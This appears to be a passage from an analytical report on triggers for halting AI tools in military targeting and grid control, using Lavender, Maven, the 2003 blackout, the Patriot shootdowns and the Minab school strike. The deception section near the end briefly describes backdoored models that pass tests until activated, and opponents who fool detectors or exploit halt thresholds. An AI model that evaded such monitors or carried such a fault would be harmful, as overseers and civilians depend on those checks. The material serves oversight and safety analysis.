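The tools are equally accurate, but Tool A puts 130 truck drivers in danger, while Tool B misses most of the launchers. A tool that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, because nearly all the vehicles are trucks. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be "99.99999 percent accurate but useless".

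Many tools give each object a score and flag those above a cut-off. If engineers lower the cut-off, the tool finds more launchers and also flags more trucks. A trigger tied to recall alone would therefore not take effect if a lower cut-off made precision collapse. Testers sometimes combine precision and recall into a single number, the F1 score, but the guidebook points out that this treats them as equally important, which they seldom are in a real mission.

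Precision also depends on how many targets are left to find. If the air force destroyed 180 of the 200 launchers and Tool A kept searching the same traffic, the tool would flag 18 of the remaining 20 launchers and still about 130 trucks, so its precision would fall from 58% to 12%. An engineer who examined the model would find nothing wrong with it. But a strike on a flagged vehicle would be far more likely to kill a truck driver, so a trigger should still take effect.

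Early reports of Project Maven's accuracy differ, perhaps because they used different measures. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* described an algorithm that could identify people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after its first combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, writes that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. The figures may come from different operations, but both could be true of the same algorithm. If it finds 80% of the real objects but also flags an even larger number of rocks and shadows, most of its detections will be wrong.

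### Ground truth after a strike

Ground truth is what was actually true. Engineers who test a tool usually know it because they parked the test vehicles themselves or labelled the images by hand. After a strike, investigators usually have to reconstruct it from witnesses and physical evidence.

US forces have seldom collected evidence on the ground. The Intercept (2020) reported that the military had inspected the site in only 16% of the 228 civilian-casualty investigations reviewed in a joint study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School. The Center's *In Search of Answers* adds that the military had failed to investigate some incidents that deserved a close look.

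Without such evidence, estimates of how many civilians died in the same strike can differ widely. In March 2017, shortly before Project Maven began, a US strike hit al-Jinah in Syria. Human rights groups said it may have killed up to 38 civilians praying at a mosque. The US general who investigated concluded that one civilian had "likely" died, and told reporters it was rare for investigators to visit the site of such a strike, as Just Security reported. For the first two years of the campaign against Islamic State, the official count was 152 civilian deaths, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated at least 1,500 civilian casualties, according to Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*. An AI tool's measured error rate could differ just as widely, depending on whose count the evaluators used.

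Staff are also scarce. In March 2026 Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that the Pentagon had cut the civilian casualty assessment team at Central Command, which directs US operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one. In April the White House called all of the roughly 13,000 targets in Iran legitimate, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. One person working full time would need more than six years to check that claim at an hour per target.

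Engineers may learn little about a tool from even a confirmed mistake unless records show whether staff used it. Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error in a February 2024 strike that killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Central Command replied that there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. An outsider can hardly check this without the targeting logs.

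Unexamined strikes distort the measured error rate. Suppose a tool contributes to 1,000 strikes and picks the wrong target in 100 of them, a true error rate of 10%. Investigators examine 60 strikes, mostly because of complaints, and confirm 30 errors. Staff will report an error rate of 3% if they count every unexamined strike as correct, or 50% if they count only the examined strikes. The bias can also change over time. When a front line moves and local journalists flee, complaints dwindle and the tool appears to improve.

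The obvious remedy is to investigate a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody has complained about. This would take intelligence staff away from finding new targets, and some sites would remain out of reach. It would still be worthwhile because, according to *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, commanders can use what they learn about past harm to reduce harm in later operations. Analysts could use the sample to measure precision but not recall, because nobody strikes a launcher that the tool has missed. To estimate recall, they would have to search a sample of the original footage themselves or test the tool on vehicles hidden at a training range.

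### The published figures for Lavender and Maven

The best-known check of a targeting tool took place about two weeks into the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. According to a +972 Magazine passage reproduced by iSideWith, Israeli intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the Lavender system had selected as targets. The staff found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. Ynetnews, following The Guardian, gave much the same account. Both stories rely on anonymous intelligence officers, probably the same ones, so the second adds little confirmation.

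A random sample is much better than waiting for complaints. But Lavender had already selected everyone in this sample, so the 90% measures precision and doesn't show how many militants the system missed. The checkers presumably relied on much the same intelligence as the system, so they could have repeated its mistakes. Affiliation with Hamas is also a loose standard for a target, since Hamas ran Gaza's civil administration as well as an armed wing.

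The check also covered only one point in time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of any process to correct the model while it was in use. If nobody repeated the sampling, the army had a baseline error rate but no way to notice if the rate later changed. Ynetnews describes a database of tens of thousands of people. On a list of 30,000, an error rate of 10% would mean 3,000 wrongly marked people, and an unnoticed rise to 15% would add 1,500.

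The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Its reply did not mention the 90% figure. If analysts examined each case thoroughly, the army would have attacked fewer wrongly marked people than a 10% error rate suggests. But Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an extract from the +972 investigation, quotes an officer who recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man, a check that would have caught very few of the errors.

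Journalists still rely on figures for Maven that Bloomberg published in early 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Air Force Times adds that its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither article gives the analysts' rate in the same conditions, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from a weakness in the software and how much from conditions that would also have hindered analysts. The articles also don't separate false positives from false negatives.

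A single reference level can mislead when accuracy depends on the weather. Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time in clear weather and 30% under cloud. In a month when 80% of its images are clear, it will average 62%. In a month when only 40% are clear, it will average 46%, even though the model has not changed. A useful trigger would compare the detector's accuracy on cloudy images with its accuracy in tests on cloudy images. It might also bar staff from using the detector under cloud.

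The Bloomberg figures are old, and Maven may well be much better now, because image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image-recognition work in 2023, lists among Maven's achievements improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* contains no error rates. NGA has also started to accredit models against formal criteria and to describe them on a standard "model card". By 2025 it had accredited two, including one within Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. If NGA published the accredited Maven model's error rates by terrain and weather, outsiders could judge whether it has improved. Even if NGA keeps the rates secret, it could give them to the units that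 use the model, which need a reference level more than outsiders do.

### What grid operators can measure within minutes

Demand forecasts are quick to check, but operators still have to choose how to average the errors. If a forecast misses by 1% in 23 hours of a day and by 15% in the hour of peak demand, the mean absolute error (the average size of the misses) is 1.6%, well below a 3% threshold. The root-mean-square error is 3.2%, above the threshold, because squaring each miss before averaging gives large misses more weight. According to the guidebook, machine-learning models often make a few extreme errors that traditional measures handle poorly. An operator who is more concerned about one very large miss than many small ones should therefore limit the largest single miss as well as the average.

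Ground truth can be hard to establish on the grid too, because operators act on the forecasts. If a forecast of very high demand leads an operator to pay factories to use less power, demand will come in below the forecast, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was right about what demand would have been without the cuts. To measure the forecast's error, the operator has to estimate how much the factories cut and add it back to the measured demand.

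Instruments also show within seconds when a voltage leaves its permitted range or a line is overloaded. These violations matter most to operators, but they are a poor measure of a single AI tool, because lightning can cause one even when the tool's advice was good, and an experienced dispatcher can keep bad advice from causing one. Engineers can isolate the tool's effect by replaying the event in a simulator with and without the advice.

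Grid operators can check an AI tool's power-flow predictions against a physics-based calculation, while targeting staff have no equivalent check. Control rooms already run a state estimator, a program that finds the voltages that best fit all the measurements from the grid. The routine simulations of possible failures start from these voltages and use the laws of electric circuits to calculate the flow on each line. Suppose an AI tool predicts that a line with a limit of 500 megawatts would carry 480 if a neighbouring line failed, but the physics-based calculation gives 530. The tool has missed an overload, and the operator can discover this in minutes without waiting for the neighbouring line to fail. If the full calculation is too slow to run on every case, which may be why the operator wanted AI, it can still run in the background on a random sample.

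Checking an AI tool against a physics-based calculation requires an accurate model of the grid. On the afternoon of the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, the state estimator at MISO, the Midwest's reliability coordinator, failed to produce usable results for hours because its model wrongly showed lines as in service. So when the two disagree, an engineer has to find out which is wrong.

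Operators can also count how often they reject a tool's advice, which works best when they can check the advice before acting on it. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) describes a US Air Force experiment in which algorithms generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans were wrong. A planner can find out that an aircraft lacks the fuel for its route before it takes off, and a grid dispatcher can test a proposed switching plan in a simulator.

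Rejections are harder to interpret when people cannot check the advice, or don't. A rise in the rejection rate from 5% to 20% might mean that the advice has got worse or that a more sceptical crew is on shift. A very low rate might mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If reviewers check only whether a target is male, as the officer in the Lavender investigation described, their rejections will show how often the system marks women but not how often it marks the wrong men. Supervisors could learn more by slipping deliberately bad recommendations into a training exercise and counting how many the staff catch.

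### When proxy measures mislead

When staff learn late or never whether a tool's outputs were correct, they can track a proxy measure in place of the error rate. The tool's confidence is a tempting choice because many models attach a confidence score to every output. For example, a trigger could require a unit to stop using a detector whose average confidence falls below 80%.

A confidence threshold could fail to flag errors, as an experimental US Air Force program shows. The program recognised targets well in perfect conditions, but its performance plunged after a subtle change, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article. It was right only about 25% of the time while its confidence stood at 90%, so an 80% threshold would not have taken effect. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training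 data. Engineers can adjust a model's scores so that about 90% of outputs with 90% confidence are correct. But they make that adjustment with data from tested conditions, and it may not hold in unfamiliar conditions, where people need the warning most.

Another proxy is a change in the inputs. According to the guidebook, engineers typically detect drift, the decline of a model as its environment changes, by comparing recent inputs with the data used to train and test it. For a detector trained on deserts, the comparison would reveal the change on the first day of snow. This requires the system to record its inputs and outputs, but the guidebook notes that these records may not be needed for any single mission. A programme manager short of money or storage could easily cut them.

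Some changes in inputs are harmless, such as a new camera that makes every image slightly bluer without affecting the detector. It is more dangerous when the inputs look the same but their relationship to the correct output changes. If thousands of households install solar panels, a demand forecast still receives ordinary temperatures and times of day, but those households draw much less power from the grid on a sunny afternoon. The operator will at least see the forecast error that same afternoon.

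Targeting data can go stale for years without such a warning. Air Force Times reported that the school in Minab, which a US missile hit on the first day of the war with Iran, had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated them. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former military officials blamed people, not AI, for the strike. Either way, a monitor that looked for unusual inputs would probably not have flagged an old record of a military site. Staff would have needed a different proxy, such as the time since someone last verified the record.

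### Harm that adds up

A trigger applied to one case at a time can miss harm that accumulates across many cases. Suppose a unit must refer a strike to a higher commander if it expects more than ten civilian deaths. It could carry out 1,000 strikes with two expected deaths each, for an expected total of 2,000, without referring any of them. On the grid, a demand forecast that is always 1% too high would never reach a 3% error threshold, but in a system with 50 gigawatts of demand, it could lead dispatchers to keep about 500 megawatts of unnecessary generation ready all year. An operator can detect this bias by averaging the signed errors, because random errors in both directions tend to cancel out and leave the bias visible.

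*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident of any kind needs an international response. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. The result is to escalate the incident, issue an alert (share information or offer support) or discard it. The researchers talked through ten incidents using the flowchart, as in an emergency-planning exercise, to see whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

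Five incidents ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that built up from many small cases. At its peak, the image generator of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might rate only two or three on the five-level severity scale, where four is the threshold for severe. One criterion let the researchers group incidents with a common cause, so they could assess the images together and escalate. Such a pattern would not be covered by laws that treat each incident separately. Gomez and colleagues contrast California's SB 53, which refers to "a single incident", with EU rules that require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

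The paper rates the images at level four or five in aggregate, but elsewhere says that they did not reach level four in any single category of harm on the quantified scale. The escalation therefore seems to have depended partly on the researchers' judgement. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently and that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of risk.

The more general finding is that triggers depend on definitions, and definitions depend on data. Nobody can measure a type of harm without collecting data on it, or tell when it has passed a threshold without defining it. In targeting, a rule to halt a tool at a 5% rate of misidentification is useless until someone defines misidentification (for example, whether identifying a Hamas accountant as a target counts) and investigates enough strikes to calculate the rate.

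For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues propose that organisations establish a normal rate and escalate when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Without a normal rate for comparison, a trigger would be active either all the time or never. A grid operator could adopt this method immediately because it has years of forecast errors to compare against. In targeting, the method would carry a serious risk, because if a tool misidentifies 10% of its targets from the first day, 10% becomes the normal rate and only an abnormal rise above it would activate the trigger. Commanders would also need an absolute limit on errors, chosen before they see how the tool performs.

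Gomez and colleagues included one military case, Israel's reported use of Lavender and Gospel, but discarded it early in the flowchart as out of scope. They were following the military exclusions in existing law and had proposed none of their own. They therefore never tested whether the later criteria would have caught targeting errors. None of the ten incidents involved a power grid.

The criterion for grouping incidents could be useful in targeting. If ten strikes went wrong because of the same outdated database, a headquarters could treat them as one large failure instead of ten small ones, but it would first have to connect them. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, observe that the information needed to recognise a pattern is often scattered across unconnected sources. After an air strike, for example, the headquarters has the log of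 what the software recommended, while the families and the local hospital know who died.

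## Failure modes that an error rate does not reveal

An error rate is an average over the cases that someone has checked. It can stay low until a system fails badly, because some failures are too rare to move the average and others stop the checking. A failure mode is a specific way a system can stop doing what its owners approved it to do. Five modes need triggers tied to a condition or an event: the monitoring fails silently, one cause disables several units, people use the system in conditions that engineers did not test, its data go out of date, and an opponent deceives it.

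### The 2003 blackout

Shortly after 2.14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm program stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The program, which was ordinary software with no AI in it, normally alerted operators when a line failed or a voltage left its permitted range. No message warned the operators that it had stalled, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

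The US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout reconstructed the next two hours in its final report (2004). At 2.32 American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, rang about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm for it. At 2.41 the server running the alarm program failed and automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted it without checking with the operators that the alarms worked. Three major lines then sagged into trees and disconnected, at 3.05, 3.32 and 3.41, although each was carrying less than its rated load. The operators and the computer staff did not discuss the missing alarms until 3.42. A fourth line failed just before 4.06, and within minutes the failures had spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving about 50 million people without power.

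MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, gave it little help. A model error had disabled MISO's state estimator. While correcting the error, an analyst turned off the program's automatic runs and then forgot to turn them back on.

Nobody seriously disputes that the alarms failed without the operators knowing. It is less certain how much working alarms would have helped. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. But the operators would have had to decide in time to disconnect a great many customers, and the trees near the lines would still have been overgrown. FirstEnergy maintained that events on one utility's system could not explain the blackout.

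Since 2018, NERC has required grid operators and reliability coordinators to have an "alarm process monitor", which notifies the people on shift when the alarm program fails. In its explanatory notes, NERC suggests a "heartbeat" or "watchdog", a program that checks for a regular signal from the alarm program and warns people when the signal stops. NERC adds that the monitor should keep working if the alarm program stalls. The rule took effect almost 15 years after the blackout, and it still requires only an alarm, without a trigger for further action.

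With a complete trigger, the computer could have sent a test alarm through the whole system every minute. If five in a row had failed to reach the operators' screens, the shift supervisor would have had ten minutes to tell MISO and the neighbouring utilities that the control room had no alarms, and to assign someone to read line flows and voltages directly. Normal work would have resumed once an engineer had found the fault and test alarms had arrived without a break for 30 minutes.

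FirstEnergy could have done all this with the technology of 2003. The trigger would have gone off by about 2.20 p.m., some 45 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. It would also have gone off whenever engineers restarted the alarm computer without telling the control room, perhaps a dozen times a year. A utility can tolerate many false alarms like these, because each would have required only a few telephone calls and an hour of one person's attention, without interrupting the power supply.

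Monitors for AI tools also need testing. If a program that checks a detector's inputs for drift has crashed, its dashboard may show no warnings, just as it would if the inputs were normal. Engineers can test the monitor by regularly feeding it inputs they know to be abnormal, such as snow scenes for a detector trained on deserts. If the monitor doesn't flag them, the unit should treat the detector as unmonitored.

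### One cause, several failures

When FirstEnergy's main server failed, its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which units meant to replace one another fail together because of a shared fault.

Shared faults can make a backup nearly useless. If two servers are each down for one hour in every 1,000 and fail independently, they will be down together for one hour in a million, or about one hour in 114 years. If a fault in the same program brings down both, they could be down together for almost nine hours a year.

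An average failure rate does not show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose a utility installed the same AI controller at 50 substations and each controller failed for one hour a year. Failures scattered through the year would be a nuisance, but if they all came in the same hour, perhaps after a faulty software update, they could black out a city.

A trigger for common-cause failures has to count failures across units. For instance, if two controllers with the same software failed within ten minutes, the shift supervisor would have to move the others to simpler controls. The supervisor would do this in stages, because many devices disconnecting at once can destabilize a grid. If the 50 controllers failed at random, independent times, two failures would fall that close together only about once in 20 years. Thunderstorms would cause more false alarms, because one storm can hit several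 substations. The utility would also need to keep a current list of which controllers share software, training data or a supplier.

### The Patriot incidents

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its computer used fixed rules to classify each object on the radar by features such as speed and path. In automatic mode, the system could fire unless an operator intervened.

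On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for this class were broad and were based on missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the Patriot's electronic request to identify itself. The board thought a fault on the aircraft was the most likely reason but could not be certain.

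The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a neighbouring battery to relay messages. The crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes what followed. Batteries began keeping their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire until someone switched the launchers to "ready". On 2 April a battery's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case the crew needed them, but the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

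The standby order was a sensible precaution, but the condition for lifting it was poor. A single command restored automatic fire, and nobody had to confirm first that the computer was classifying objects correctly.

The Patriot missile system's error rate would not have revealed the danger to friendly aircraft. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that about 60 Patriot units had engaged only nine ballistic missiles while operating amid some 41,000 allied flights. It estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in two million observations would be an error rate of one in a million, which might pass any acceptance test. One of the board's main criticisms was that the Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the skies over Iraq, which were full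 of friendly aircraft.

A trigger based on tested conditions could have applied before the first shot. Suppose engineers had tested automatic mode with up to 20 friendly flights an hour. A battery's commander would have to take it out of automatic mode immediately if more than 20 passed through its area in an hour, or if it lacked its own data link to headquarters for five minutes. The commander would also have to hold fire on each object until headquarters confirmed it with another kind of sensor. The battalion commander could restore automatic mode after an hour with the link working and traffic below the limit.

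Commanders could easily observe both conditions, since they had the flight schedules and knew which equipment had not arrived. Waiting for confirmation would probably have saved the Tornado, and would probably also have prevented the shot on 2 April if the confirming sensor was immune to the interference. Switching off automatic mode would not have saved the Tornado by itself, because the crew that fired on it had time to decide and accepted the computer's classification, an example of automation bias.

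This trigger would have had much more serious drawbacks than FirstEnergy's. With 41,000 flights in about a month, many batteries would have been under the restriction nearly all the time, and a crew that waits for confirmation of a real missile may wait too long. If a trigger would be in effect almost permanently, the system as it stands is probably unsuited to the job. Commanders would have done better to rule out automatic fire from the start, except during confirmed missile attacks.

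### AI in a cascading failure

A power grid departs furthest from tested conditions during a cascade, when one failure causes another. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that operators should trust AI least at these times. A model learns to handle the normal variation in its training data, but a cascade can put the grid into a state that the data never contained. The model may then fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Its mistakes can also spread to other infrastructure that depends on electricity and communications.

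Conventional tools fail in a crisis too. FirstEnergy's alarm program and MISO's state estimator were both conventional, and PJM's tools could not handle the multiple failures in the windstorm of 2022. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress, information overload and bias also impair human judgement in a crisis, and that a stream of AI alerts can make the overload worse. They would still fully automate some jobs, such as stopping a cascading failure that moves too fast for people.

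Engineers can train a model on thousands of simulated cascades that no dispatcher has seen, but the simulations contain only failures that someone thought to include. Before the 2003 blackout, few engineers would have simulated three lines touching trees while carrying less than their rated loads, with the alarms silent.

Sharma and Pursiainen make a conceptual argument and do not report an experiment comparing AI with older tools, so their work cannot show which does worse. In practice, though, the two tend to fail differently. A state estimator that cannot fit its measurements often produces no solution, or one with large errors that an engineer can see. A neural network normally produces an answer for any input, including one far outside its training data. Operators therefore need a separate trigger for the neural network more than for the state estimator.

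The simplest rule counts the major lines out of service. If engineers have tested an AI tool with up to three lines out, the rule could require the shift supervisor to stop acting on the tool's advice when a fourth is lost, unless a physics-based simulation confirms that advice. The supervisor could rely on the tool again once no more than three lines were out. The grid operator could check ten years of outage records to see how often the rule would have taken effect. If it would have done so every week, engineers should test the tool with more lines out before anyone relies on it.

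### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths and later reduced the figure to 156. By June the United States had not formally admitted causing the deaths, but Tomahawk fragments and the preliminary US inquiry both point to American missiles.

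It was easy to see that the school was separate from the Revolutionary Guard's naval base next door. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as part of the base. The agency had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, according to The New York Times (2026). That may help explain why the record was so old.

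A US analyst noticed the change years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share it, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool also detected the change but that its findings never reached the targeting database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

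The Pentagon's target-development software contained warnings about old data. CNN's anonymous sources alleged that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

The role of AI is harder to establish. In the first weeks, officials said an AI system was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation were describing a chain of failures that included old intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, but the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision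 (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

These accounts can all be true. If the database labels a school as a naval building, software that reads the database correctly may recommend the school as a target, and an officer who trusts both may approve it. Just Security argues that the AI then did not create the error but may have lent the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". A test of the software would find no fault, so an error-rate trigger would never take effect.

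On 17 September a UN-backed fact-finding mission said it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks (Naharnet, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The officer leading the Pentagon's own investigation reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April. Officials were holding the report back until at least 3 November, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

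The targeting software already measured the age of its data, but apparently nothing required anyone to act on the warnings. A full trigger could require the software to take a fixed site off the strike list if nobody had checked the site's use against a recent image in the past 90 days. The head of target development would then have 24 hours to get an analyst to review the site. The site would return to the list when the analyst confirmed its current use from an image less than a week old.

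The software would have to measure the age of intelligence from the last time someone examined the site. If it used the last edit to the record, correcting a spelling mistake would make ten-year-old intelligence look new. The rule would also need to stop commanders from dismissing warnings in bulk, by letting them overrule holds only one target at a time, with a signature and a reason for each. Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic than a war-crimes prosecution, provided that investigators can tie the failure to a particular person. Signatures would make it easier to identify that person.

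This condition was visible long before the strike. An analyst who opened a recent image would probably have noticed the sports field and the separate entrances. The analyst could also have found the school's website, which The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes.

The rule would also have held up many legitimate strikes. Analysts could not update all the records before the war began, so the backlog must have been large, though there is no public count. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 or so targets struck in the first 24 hours had old records and that each review took half an hour. The reviews would have taken 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 analysts. If the school was the only error among them, 399 of the 400 holds would have been false alarms. However, the reviews would have added only a day's work in a war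 whose start date the attackers chose, and a fixed target such as a naval base would not have moved in the meantime.

For a missile launcher on a truck, 90 days would be far too long, and even an hour might be too long. Commanders would need a different limit for each type of target, and for the most mobile ones they would have to rely on live surveillance.

Alternatively, the software could suspend a listed site whenever an analyst or another system reported signs of civilian use there, until someone resolved the discrepancy. This would cause far fewer false alarms than an age limit, since most military buildings never show such signs. It would work only if the systems shared their findings, which they did not do at Minab.

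A source told CNN that officials knew within days that old information had caused the mistake. That finding should also have started a wider check. Other targets came from the same database, so one confirmed error could have required Central Command to stop strikes based on similarly old records until analysts had reviewed them.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that Central Command "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews, although this information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Cohen's sources said that Defense Intelligence Agency analysts almost always conduct a detailed review after a strike this notable, but that nobody had ordered one by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this review. Either way, the review was only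 customary, so leaders could skip it, and a set trigger would have made it compulsory.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm has often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing tasks. He added that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Suppliers may be ready to sell them now, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how civilian protection has become part of the company's sales pitch. A compulsory hold on old records would be a good feature to request, and it requires no advance in AI.

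### Deception by an opponent

An opponent can deliberately make a system err by changing either what it observes or what it learns. Past error rates are a poor guide to this danger because the opponent chooses when and where the errors happen. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a model someone has tampered with can appear to work normally until the attacker activates the fault. It would pass every routine test until then.

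Concealment can also distort the error rate. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Checking only the objects that the system flags would not reveal the missed targets.

A unit can look for deception by comparing sources that an opponent would find hard to fool at the same time. For example, it could check a random sample of a detector's results each day against a different type of sensor. If the two disagreed in an area twice as often as in tests, the intelligence officer on duty would have to send every recommendation from that area for independent review until analysts had explained the difference. A single confirmed case of an outsider gaining access to the model or its training data would justify halting the tool until engineers had restored a version they could verify.

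Comparing the sensors would produce false alarms, because fog or dust can affect one type of sensor but not the other. The unit could reduce these false alarms by using separate reference levels for bad weather, but this could make it easier for an opponent to hide in a storm.

Opponents can also exploit the trigger for halting a system. If they learn that a certain level of disagreement forces the unit to stop using its detector, they can try to cause that disagreement just before an attack. Power companies face the same problem if an attacker can make an AI tool look faulty during a storm. Owners can keep the exact thresholds secret and respond to suspected deception with extra checks before a full halt. They also need a slower fallback method that people have practised, so that an opponent gains little by forcing them to use it.

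## How much error is acceptable

A stricter trigger stops more faulty systems, but it also stops more sound ones. Engineers can estimate how often it will do each, but they cannot measure how many needless halts are worth accepting to prevent one disaster, because that depends on how much people value lives against time and money.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) recounts the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the judgements that remain once experts have estimated the risks: how to weigh harm against benefit, how much to spend on reducing the harm, and how to treat uncertainty about both.

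### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose a commander suspects that a targeting tool has developed a fault. Let *p* be the probability that it has, *H* the harm from halting a sound tool, and *F* the net harm from leaving a faulty one running. *F* is net because a faulty tool may still do some useful work, and the people or older software that replaced it would also make mistakes.

If the commander halts the tool, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*H*, since the halt is a mistake only if the tool is sound. If the commander leaves it running, the expected cost is *pF*. Halting is the better choice when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

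*p* > *H*/(*H* + *F*)

If leaving a faulty tool running is 99 times as harmful as a needless halt (*F* = 99*H*), the commander should halt when the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. This threshold rises to 50% if the two are equally harmful (*F* = *H*).

People can agree on the statistics and still disagree about whether to halt a system, because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Suppose a tool is faulty on one day in 1,000, and its monitor gives a warning on 90% of faulty days and 1% of the others. After a warning, the probability of a fault is only about 8%, because sound days are so much more common. A commander who believes that running a faulty tool is 99 times as harmful as halting a sound one should stop the tool, while one who believes the two are equally harmful should carry on.

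A planning cell preparing next week's strikes has time to spare. If it halts its tool needlessly, the staff must work late or postpone some strikes, but if it relies on a faulty tool, it may kill a family. A 1% threshold for halting seems reasonable in this case.

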